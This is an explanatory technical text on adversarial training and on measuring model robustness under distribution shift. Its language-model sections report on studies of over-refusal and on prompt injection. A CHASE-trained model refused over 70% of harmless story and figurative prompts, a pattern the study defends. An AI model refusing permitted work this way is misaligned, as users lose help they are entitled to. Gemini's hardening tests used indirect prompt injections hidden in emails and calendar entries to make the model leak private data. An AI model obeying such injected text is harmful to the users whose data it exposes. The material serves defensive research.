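The absolute values of the model's weights sum to 3.5. If the margin is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the attack reduces the margin by 0.35 to 0.25, so the prediction stays correct. At ε = 0.2, the attack reduces the margin by 0.7 to −0.1, so the prediction fails. The threshold is ε = 0.6 / 3.5, or about 0.17. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with each margin reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and this reduction is smaller for models with smaller weights.

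The same formula explains why tiny changes to an image can do so much damage. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. If a linear model had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each value, and the values ran from 0 to 1, an attack with ε = 8/255 would lower the margin by 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the margin by about 0.017.

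### The training loop

For a neural network there is no such formula, so the training program has to search for a damaging change. Mądry and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and add a random change from S to each one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
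3. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the total change to a colour value now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection back into the perturbation set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the altered examples, keeping the original labels.

The search in steps 1 to 5 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Suppose the search starts a colour value of 100 at 103 and the gradient is positive at every step. Two steps take the value to 107. A third would take it to 109, which is 9 above the original, so the projection returns it to 108. The search starts again each time the image is used in training, so the attack always targets the model's current parameters.

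Danskin's theorem supports step 6. Under the theorem, if the search has found the worst change, reducing the loss at that point also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the search is approximate, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

Because the search is approximate, a developer who finds no harmful perturbation can't claim that none exists. To estimate how much their search missed, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better. But the trained CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one, so a longer search found more failures.

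The second of these figures is an estimate of the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every change in S. Its clean accuracy, on unaltered test images, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

### TRADES

The standard objective doesn't let a developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs are wrong without any attack. Others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

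min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an allowed change to the image can move the model's output from its output on the original. The second term does not use the label y, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images, and it is zero for a model that gives the same wrong output throughout the perturbation set. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets how heavily changes in the output are penalised.

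Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with a twenty-step search:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β. Two developers who both report "TRADES on CIFAR-10" may therefore have very different models if they chose different values of β.

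Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. They divide a line into strips of width ε and alternate the right label from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of 0%, but an attacker can flip every answer by moving the point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example depends on the right label changing within a distance of ε, which seldom happens with photographs at ε = 8/255. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much accuracy an image classifier must give up.

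### The link to DRO

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that adversarial training is itself a form of DRO. The uncertainty set is an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, in which the opponent can move each example by at most ε and can't change its label. Moving one example doesn't limit how far the opponent can move the others, so the opponent can choose the worst move for every example at once. The worst-case average loss therefore equals the average of the worst-case losses, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues.

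The same training run could therefore be accurately described by either name. Hu and colleagues' objection to reweighting single examples does not apply here, because the opponent alters the examples instead of reweighting them. Bai and colleagues also derive an approximation for small ε, in which the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the average sum of the absolute gradients with respect to the inputs. In a linear model those gradients are proportional to the weights, which connects the general case to the linear one.

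Other Wasserstein balls limit the movement of the dataset as a whole instead of each example. For instance, an attacker might need to change the colour values of four images by 2, 6, 10 and 14 respectively to get them misclassified. With a limit of 8 for each image, the attacker succeeds on two. If 8 is instead the limit on the root mean square of the four changes, the attacker can leave the fourth image alone, change the others by 2, 6 and 10, and succeed on three. Bai and colleagues note that, at the same radius, the distributional threat model is always at least as hard to resist as the per-image one.

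Sinha and colleagues proposed distributional threat models in 2018, along with a training method that penalises the opponent for distance instead of setting a hard limit. According to Bai and colleagues, the papers that used these threats to motivate their training still tested the models with ordinary per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues provide a distributional attack, but they only sketch training methods and leave their evaluation to later work. Distributional threats may suit natural changes, where a few inputs change a lot and most barely change, better than deliberate attacks, because someone attacking a single image has no reason to save effort for the next one. A developer who claims protection against distributional threats needs to test for it with distributional attacks.

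### Current results and the loss of clean accuracy

The best-known public record of results is RobustBench, a leaderboard of image classifiers tested with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected RobustBench's results in July 2026 and compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The last column of the table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, counting only the robust models that can be compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

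| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

Out of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the leading model gets 64 wrong with no attack at all. It gets another 183 right until an attacker changes them, and 753 stay right. That is a large advance on the 45.8% of 2017, probably larger than the two figures suggest, since AutoAttack is normally a harder test than PGD alone. But it still leaves an attacker with a success on about one image in four, under changes that people would hardly see. (The ImageNet figure allows changes only half as large, so it is not comparable with the other two.)

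These are the best results on RobustBench as of July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so someone may have published a better result elsewhere. All three leading models also use MeanSparse, a technique that developers apply after training, so their scores are not the result of adversarial training alone.

Bunzel's estimates of the accuracy loss are rough. He took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and model libraries, so the robust and ordinary models can differ in training data and tuning as well as in method. For ImageNet, he used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes instead of later, improved ones, which may make the loss look smaller than it is. His CIFAR-10 average is close to the drop from 95.2% to 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues found with their own network. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robustness rarely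 report the ordinary model's accuracy. Without it, a buyer who reads "84% clean accuracy" can't tell whether robust training lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

### Compute

Each step of the inner search takes about as much work as an ordinary training update, so training with a seven-step search takes about eight times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times. Robust training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training had worked on them.

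A search with a single large step needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training, by Wong's estimate. In the linear example, one step finds the exact worst change, but in a neural network the change it finds may be far from the worst. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly. Later one-step methods often avoid it, but not at every perturbation size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several methods on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation sizes. At the smallest, an improved one-step method reached a robust accuracy of 22.7%, compared with 23.8% for ten-step PGD. At the largest, the one-step method fell to 0%, while ten-step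 PGD reached 4.1%.

### Robust overfitting and the credit for new methods

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained image networks get worse if training runs for too long, which seldom happens with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on four datasets and with several training methods, including TRADES.

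The finding changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES against 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, a gain of almost ten points. Rice and colleagues stopped the older method at its best point and got 56.8%. When they let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping alone could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to the algorithm. Their figures are slightly too high because they used the test set to choose the stopping point. Developers should choose it using separate validation data and report that they did.

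Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including penalties on large weights and data augmentation, and none clearly beat early stopping. The one partial exception was training with additional unlabelled images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) extended that idea in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, adding 20 million images made by an image generator to a dataset of 50,000 real ones. Without the generated images, the best model appeared around epoch 86 of 400 (an epoch is one pass through the data). With them, the best model appeared at the end of training, and early stopping made little difference.

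Data of this kind seems to account for much of the rise since 2020. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten models from RobustBench, lists Wang and colleagues' model at 70.7%, less than five points below the current record. However, that model is also much larger than the early ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of size.

New variants of the algorithm keep appearing, usually with smaller gains. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Rice and colleagues gained 8.2 points by stopping training early. Before crediting a new method with a five-point gain, a reader needs to know that the new model and the baseline had the same data, network and stopping rule.

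### Changes outside the perturbation set

The objective does not require a model to resist changes outside S. In the linear example, the prediction stays the same when an attacker can move all three inputs by 0.1, but a change outside S, such as moving only the first input by slightly more than 0.3, can still flip it.

Mądry and colleagues saw this in their MNIST network, which they trained with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy held for changes up to that size and dropped sharply just beyond it. The network also kept considerable resistance to attacks that limit the total size of the change, so protection can extend beyond the set of changes used in training, but a developer has to test for it. Auto-ART tests with three different measures of the size of a change and claims that this exposes failures that a single measure would hide. Rotations and shifts of the whole image fall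 outside all sets defined by such measures, because a small rotation can change many colour values by a large amount. Most differences between two hospitals' scanners also fall outside them.

### Language models

Developers can't apply the loop directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's colour value can. One solution, which OpenAI used for Atlas, is to train the model on malicious text from an automated red team, a program that writes and refines attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, use "adversarial training" loosely for any method that trains on adversarial data. This definition is broader than the one for images, because it includes training on a fixed set of old attacks without searching for attacks on the current model.

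The other solution is to attack the numbers inside the model. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through many layers. Shi and colleagues describe work by Xhonneux and colleagues, who search for damaging changes to the embeddings. This takes much less computation than searching over text, and a second term in their loss preserves the model's usefulness. Casper and colleagues change the values in the hidden layers instead, hoping to cover kinds of failure that nobody has an example of yet.

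These methods bring back the inner search and a limit ε, but the limit is hard to interpret because attackers send text, and nobody can say which texts correspond to a change of a given size in a hidden layer. Shi and colleagues report that the resistance Xhonneux and colleagues obtained can transfer to attacks in real text, but *CHASE* (2026), a study of adversarially trained language models, lists the same work among methods that train and test on one family of attacks. A developer who uses such a method should therefore report results against text attacks.

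### The hardening of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed developer's account of this kind of training. They wanted Gemini to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user. In their tests, the user asks for a summary of an email or calendar entry that the attacker has written. The attack succeeds only if the model then calls a function that passes on private data from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

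Google DeepMind built the training data in three stages. First, its researchers generated conversations with a variety of tools and private data. Then their automated searches produced many thousands of malicious texts that worked. To get an example of good behaviour for each successful attack, they added a warning to the prompt, collected the responses in which the model resisted, and used another model to remove any that did anything other than carry out the user's request. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the result and added adversarial training by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need written examples of good responses.

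The table gives the attack success rate of the best text that each of three search methods found when run afresh against each model. The first two methods produce ordinary language, and the third searches over strings of word fragments. Google included the email tool in the training data and held back the calendar tool.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
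| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which is a difference in percentage points, from an average of 89.4% to 42.1%. But an attacker would use the best of the three methods, and with that the success rate fell by 46 points for email and by only 5 for the calendar. TAP, the best method, also needed fewer queries to find its best text against Gemini 2.5 (2,160 in each case) than against Gemini 2.0.

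Shi and colleagues also tested 1,799 prompts containing malicious texts that they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had not also searched for new attacks against it.

None of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability limited the improvement, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If they are right, the training had a larger effect than the table shows. Measuring that effect would require a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, and they report no such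 test.

The same gap affects their claim that adversarial training needn't harm a model's general performance. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, which is level with other top models. The score shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but not whether the same model would have scored higher without the training.

In the hardest case, a simple safeguard reduced attack success more than adversarial training did. When Shi and colleagues placed a warning against revealing private information after the calendar entry, TAP's success rate fell from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. They caution that the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker wants a single function call, than it would against more complicated attacks. It could also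 stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. They recommend several layers of defence, including adversarial training.

### New attacks and needless refusals

The calendar results concern a new tool but not new search methods, because Shi and colleagues used the same three search methods to generate training data and to test the model. They acknowledge that the training may give some protection against other methods, but say that nobody can quantify it.

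CHASE addresses this question for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful answers from the model. It trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, without fixed templates or access to the target model's internals. CHASE reports that a model trained against this attacker became robust to a broader range of attacks than models trained against fixed templates, and that this is the first such finding to its authors' knowledge. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single study.

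The gain came with many needless refusals. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the trained model refused more than 70% of those that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or safe requests framed as games or stories. It answered more than 60% of the factual prompts, so it could still have refused many ordinary questions.

CHASE defends this pattern on the grounds that jailbreaks mostly use the same fictional and playful framings. That may be a reasonable choice for some products, but refusing stories would be a serious defect in a writing assistant. It also changes what the robustness result means, because a model that refuses stories will resist attacks disguised as stories whether or not it can recognise a harmful one.

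The different tasks may explain why Google reports no such damage. An indirect prompt injection nearly always comes alongside a legitimate request, and the training examples show the model carrying out that request. The right response to a jailbreak is normally to refuse, so a model trained only on attacks can do well by refusing more of everything. Either way, developers should report results on harmless requests from before and after the training.

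### The settings that define a run

"Adversarially trained" can describe very different procedures, as two of the runs above illustrate.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 network (Mądry and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 (Shi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Each colour value moves by at most 8 out of 255 | Malicious text inside material that a tool retrieves |
| Inner search | Seven steps of size 2 from a random start | Three automated search methods, whose best texts seed thousands more |
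| Source of the attacks | A new search against the current model at every update | Texts prepared before supervised fine-tuning |
| Stage of training | Throughout | Fine-tuning, with further reinforcement learning |

Of the four, the perturbation set most directly restricts what a developer can claim. For images, the developer can specify it with a type of limit and a value of ε. Language models have no equivalent number, so the developer has to describe where the attacker can place text, what the attacker wants the model to do, and which tools and languages the training covered.

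A model trained with a weak inner search may learn to resist only the attacks that search can find, rather than the whole set. Developers should therefore report the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts or, for text, the search methods and the number of queries. Wong advises that the search only has to be strong enough in training but must be very strong in testing. A test that reuses the training search can overstate robustness, as it did for Mądry and colleagues, whose network lost another four points under a longer attack.

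The source and date of the attacks matter because models change. When Mądry and colleagues tested their network on attacks computed against an ordinarily trained copy, it classified 86.0% of images correctly, almost as many as with no attack. Attacks computed against the network itself reduced this to 45.8%. A developer who trained on a stored collection of attacks should say which model the attacks targeted and when the collection was last updated.

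Finally, the developer should say at what stage adversarial training took place and what came after it. Later fine-tuning for another purpose could weaken the model's resistance to attacks, so results from a test run straight after adversarial training may not apply to the version customers receive.

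## Measuring performance under distribution shift

To find out how well a training method worked, a developer has to test the model on data that differ from the training data. The developer must choose which kind of shift to test, which data to use, which figure to report and how to pick the final model. These choices can change the results for the same training method by many points.

### Choosing a shift and a test set

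The easiest test alters data the developer already has. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The developer already knows the right answers and can set the strength of each corruption. But the altered photographs still show the same objects from the same angles, so the test can't measure how a model handles new objects or angles. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such shifts "synthetic" and reserve "natural" for those in test sets of unmodified images.

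Natural shifts usually involve new places, new times or a new mixture of people. WILDS, for example, tests models on tissue slides from new hospitals. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) includes similar tests on tabular data. One compares records from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, when euro-zone interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. Others move a model between US states, or to borrowers with graduate degrees, who tend to have higher credit limits. The paper also uses a statistical bound to separate harmful shifts, which lower accuracy, from benign ones. Stable accuracy under a benign shift is weak evidence of robustness, because an ordinary model would probably have kept its accuracy too.

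When only the proportions of groups change, measuring performance requires no new data. If a developer reports accuracy for each group, readers can calculate the average accuracy for any mixture of those groups.

In medicine, where new data are expensive, researchers sometimes simulate a shift. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates shifts in data on gut bacteria. Tabular foundation models are pre-trained on many tables and classify new cases by comparing them with labelled examples, without further training. The study gave the models clean examples and then altered the cases to be classified. It removed abundant but uninformative bacteria, added false zeros, or replaced real zeros with false readings, always leaving the most informative bacteria in place. Performance fell under every alteration on six datasets, and it fell most with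 the false readings. These results show which kinds of error reduce performance most, but not how often a new laboratory would make them.

Test sets can also go out of date. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of research on AI governance, describe an argument that ImageNet-C often no longer counts as a shift for models trained on data from across the web. ImageNet-A has a different problem, because its makers kept only photographs that one ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ordinary accuracy than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on such a test set partly reflects how its makers chose the images.

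A low score on new data may mean only that the cases are harder or the labels worse. Taori and colleagues guarded against this by using natural test sets that people had checked thoroughly. They also cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of its test set, although models did worse on ImageNetV2. Scores can also be too high because training data has leaked into the test set. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reports that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 have duplicates in its training set. Removing them lowered models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. A hospital that puts some of a patient's scans in the training set and others in the test set creates a similar problem.

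### Accuracy, drop and gain over a baseline

Taori and colleagues use two models to show why the choice of measure matters. The first two columns of figures in the table come from their example. The predicted accuracies are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

| | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Drop | Predicted on shifted test | Gain over prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68% | +7 points |
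| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 80% | −4 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate than model A on the shifted data, but model A loses much less accuracy under the shift. A buyer who expects the shifted conditions should prefer B. A researcher who wants to know which training method produced robustness has more reason to look at A, because B's advantage may come from its higher overall accuracy.

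The last column is what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. β comes from a line fitted to the two accuracies of 78 ImageNet models trained without any robustness method. Before the fit, each accuracy p was converted to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, so a developer who switched to a more accurate ordinary network could expect higher ImageNetV2 accuracy without doing anything to improve robustness.

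A model can have positive effective robustness even if its robustness method made it less accurate under distribution shift. In one of their tests, Taori and colleagues score a model on the frame it handles worst in each short run of similar video frames. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the score predicted from their ordinary accuracy. But among ResNet-50 networks, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the model without a robustness method. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this direct difference, which they call relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

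The developer of a private medical classifier rarely has dozens of comparable models from which to estimate β. Without them, the report should at least give the classifier's accuracy on ordinary and shifted data side by side, with the same two figures for a baseline.

The link between ordinary and shifted performance also appears in newer models for tabular data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three tasks, and those that did better on ordinary data tended to do better on shifted data. In the first task, the models learned from data on other US regions to predict voter turnout in the South. The second concerned lead in children's blood, and the ordinary and shifted data differed in household poverty. The third concerned home loans, and the proportion of people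 who repaid differed. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on shifted data, with the smallest drop for voting and the largest for the lead task. The models they class as pre-trained on real tables had the highest scores but no smaller drops.

Their metric is a poor fit for the loan task. It depends only on how applicants are ranked, so it may not change when the proportion who repay does, even if many more or fewer decisions are wrong at a fixed cut-off. A developer who expects this kind of shift should also report error rates at the cut-off the product uses.

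### Error bars and the lowest of several groups

For an accuracy p measured on n independent test cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each waterbird group in the Waterbirds test set has 642 cases, so an accuracy of 90% on one of these groups has a margin of about 2.3 points. For a group of 50, the margin at the same accuracy is about 8.3 points. The formula is only rough for small groups with high accuracy. For 45 right answers out of 50, it gives a range of 81.7% to 98.3%. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Taori and colleagues use, calculates the range from exact binomial probabilities and gives 78.2% to 96.7%.

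Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards, even though each group's own measured accuracy is not. Suppose ten groups have 50 test cases each and the model's true accuracy is 90% in all of them. Some groups will score above 90% by chance and others below, and the lowest score will be about 83% on average. In roughly one test in five, at least one group will score 80% or less. With 642 cases in every group, the lowest score will average about 88%.

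The bias grows with the number of groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) approximate the expected lowest measured accuracy among G groups as μ − σ√(2 log G), where μ is the true accuracy and σ is the standard deviation of a group's measured accuracy. For the ten groups above, this gives 80.9%, which correctly predicts a drop but overstates it by about two percentage points. A developer who divides the same test set into more groups will tend to report a lower worst-group accuracy for the same model. Readers should check the number and size of the groups before comparing worst-group figures from two reports.

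Researchers have several ways to put an interval around the minimum. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, draws 1,000 random samples from the test set, finds the worst group in each, and reports the middle 95% of the results. This method allows for uncertainty about which group is worst, but it doesn't remove the downward bias, because resampling adds its own noise.

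Another approach is to make every group's interval wide enough that all of them hold at once. With ten groups of 50, a 99.5% interval for each widens the margin from 8.3 to 11.9 points. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) points out that a single correction for all groups has to be large enough for the smallest, which makes the intervals for the rest needlessly wide. It proposes bounds that take each group's size into account.

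When a developer trains a model several times, the worst-group score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose group 1 scores 70% in one run and 90% in the next, while group 2 scores 90% and then 70%. Taking the worst group in each run and then averaging gives 70%. Averaging each group across runs first gives 80% for both, so the worst-group score is 80%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) takes the worst group within each run first and warns readers that its figure won't match the group averages it displays. That order better reflects what a customer will get, since a customer receives the model from one run.

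Group definitions can make a bigger difference than any of these calculations. Zhai and colleagues distinguish overlapping groups, such as "white", "other", "male" and "female", from separate ones, such as "white men" and "white women". If four separate groups are the same size, and accuracy is 95% for white men and "other" women but 75% for white women and "other" men, then all four overlapping groups score 85%. Reporting only the overlapping groups would hide the ten-point shortfall for white women and "other" men.

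*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a method for developers who have no group labels. It uses each case's recorded features to estimate the model's expected loss, then averages the expected loss over the worst fraction α of cases and gives a confidence interval for the result. Averaging the largest individual losses instead could count a case as hard because of one unlucky error. The method can find only groups that the recorded features distinguish.

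Error bars from repeated training runs don't cover the uncertainty from a small test set. Loza and colleagues report the variation over five random seeds, but the ordinary test set in their loan task has only 278 cases. By a standard formula, a score of 0.72 on so few cases has a margin of about ±0.06 even in the best case, where half the people repaid. That margin is as large as the biggest drop in the study. It may also help explain why they describe every model as doing worse under shift while their summary includes a few small improvements.

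### Choosing the final model

The validation data that a developer uses to choose among candidate models limit what the test result can support.

| Data used to choose the model | Where the test result applies |
|---|---|
| Cases from the training sites | New sites that supply no data beforehand |
| Validation cases with group labels | Uses where somebody can label the groups, even if training needed no labels |
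| Unlabelled cases from the new site | Sites that hand over records before deployment |
| Labelled cases from the new site | Sites that first label some of their own cases |

Group labels can make a large difference during model selection, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found with group DRO. A developer who says a method "needs no group labels" should therefore confirm that they used none to select the model either.

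Training on data from the new site can matter just as much. Mussard and colleagues used software to repaint photographs in 20 styles, such as clouds or Chinese art, then trained bird classifiers on one style and tested them on another. Across 25 pairs of styles, accuracy averaged 77.2% with ordinary training and 92.2% with a method that also trained on unlabelled images in the new style. Both figures are valid measures of performance under shift, but only the first describes a model that had not been trained on images in the new style.

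Choosing models by worst-group accuracy is noisy when there are many small groups, as explained above. Mussard and colleagues suggest using the average accuracy of the three worst groups instead. With 64 groups, this raised worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets, by ten points on bird photographs and by about one to seven points on the other four. With 16 groups, it helped on only three of the six. These results all come from models trained on subsampled groups, so other training methods may benefit less.

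Developers should not use the test set to choose which version of a model to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores best on 50 test cases. If the versions made their errors independently, the chosen one would score about 97% on average. In practice, versions share many errors, so the gap is smaller, but the reported score is still too high.

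Liao and colleagues found that reusing test sets does less damage than theory would suggest. Researchers have reused the test sets of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and other popular benchmarks for a decade, with little or no overfitting. This is reassuring about overall accuracy on benchmarks with thousands of test cases, but much less so about a worst-group score based on 50 cases, where a few lucky answers can decide which model scores highest.

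### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicts robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, the correlation between performance on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For performance under adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

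Robustness did carry over in some cases. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted and 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without adversarial training. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, also predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness across all corruptions did. The evidence is therefore against assuming that robustness carries over, but doesn't rule it out.

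A Stanford team with funding from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, later tested more than 500 models on animal photographs, medical images of possible cancer, and satellite images. They measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of very different data, the reliability of the model's stated confidence, and resistance to attack. Almost every change to training improved only one of these five measures. For instance, training on altered copies of images improved accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve detection or the reliability of stated confidence.

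Pre-training was the main exception in the CSET project. Models that started from a pre-trained network scored over 10% higher on a combined measure, with a small loss on familiar data. But all nine models in the study by Loza and colleagues were pre-trained, and their performance still tended to fall under distribution shift.

Improving one kind of robustness can harm another. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) reviews evidence that adversarial training can make a classifier worse at rejecting objects from classes it never learned. Spratling also criticises the common practice of measuring accuracy on familiar images with the rejection rule switched off, then switching it on to test unknown objects. In use, the rule would apply to every image and reject some familiar ones too.

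Jiang and colleagues also conclude in their survey that no single method protects uniformly against corruptions, changes in group proportions and mismatches between images and text. The ranking of methods can change even within one kind of shift. Mussard and colleagues found that group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on their photographs of dogs with four groups, but subsampling overtook it with 64. A developer should therefore list the shifts it tested and report a separate result for each, because a single robustness score can combine a large gain on one shift with a loss on another.

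### Signs of a misleading result

Some problems are visible from the report alone:

- The developer defined the groups after seeing the results. Suppose a model gets 70% right on 50 patients from one clinic and 92% on 450 from another. Merging the two into a "regional" group produces a respectable 89.8%. The same freedom can also make a model look worse, since a critic who searches through hundreds of possible groups will find a bad one by luck. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* states openly that its intervals ignore the uncertainty from choosing groups. It is better to fix the groups before the test or to confirm the finding on new data.
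- The report gives only an average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, has a mean score of 78.2 when it moves between US states. Its score on the worst group is 64.3.
- The developer presents a synthetic shift as a real one. Changing the colours of slides from one hospital may imitate another hospital's stain, but it isn't a test "across hospitals", because the patients, the scanner and the pathologists who supplied the labels all stay the same.
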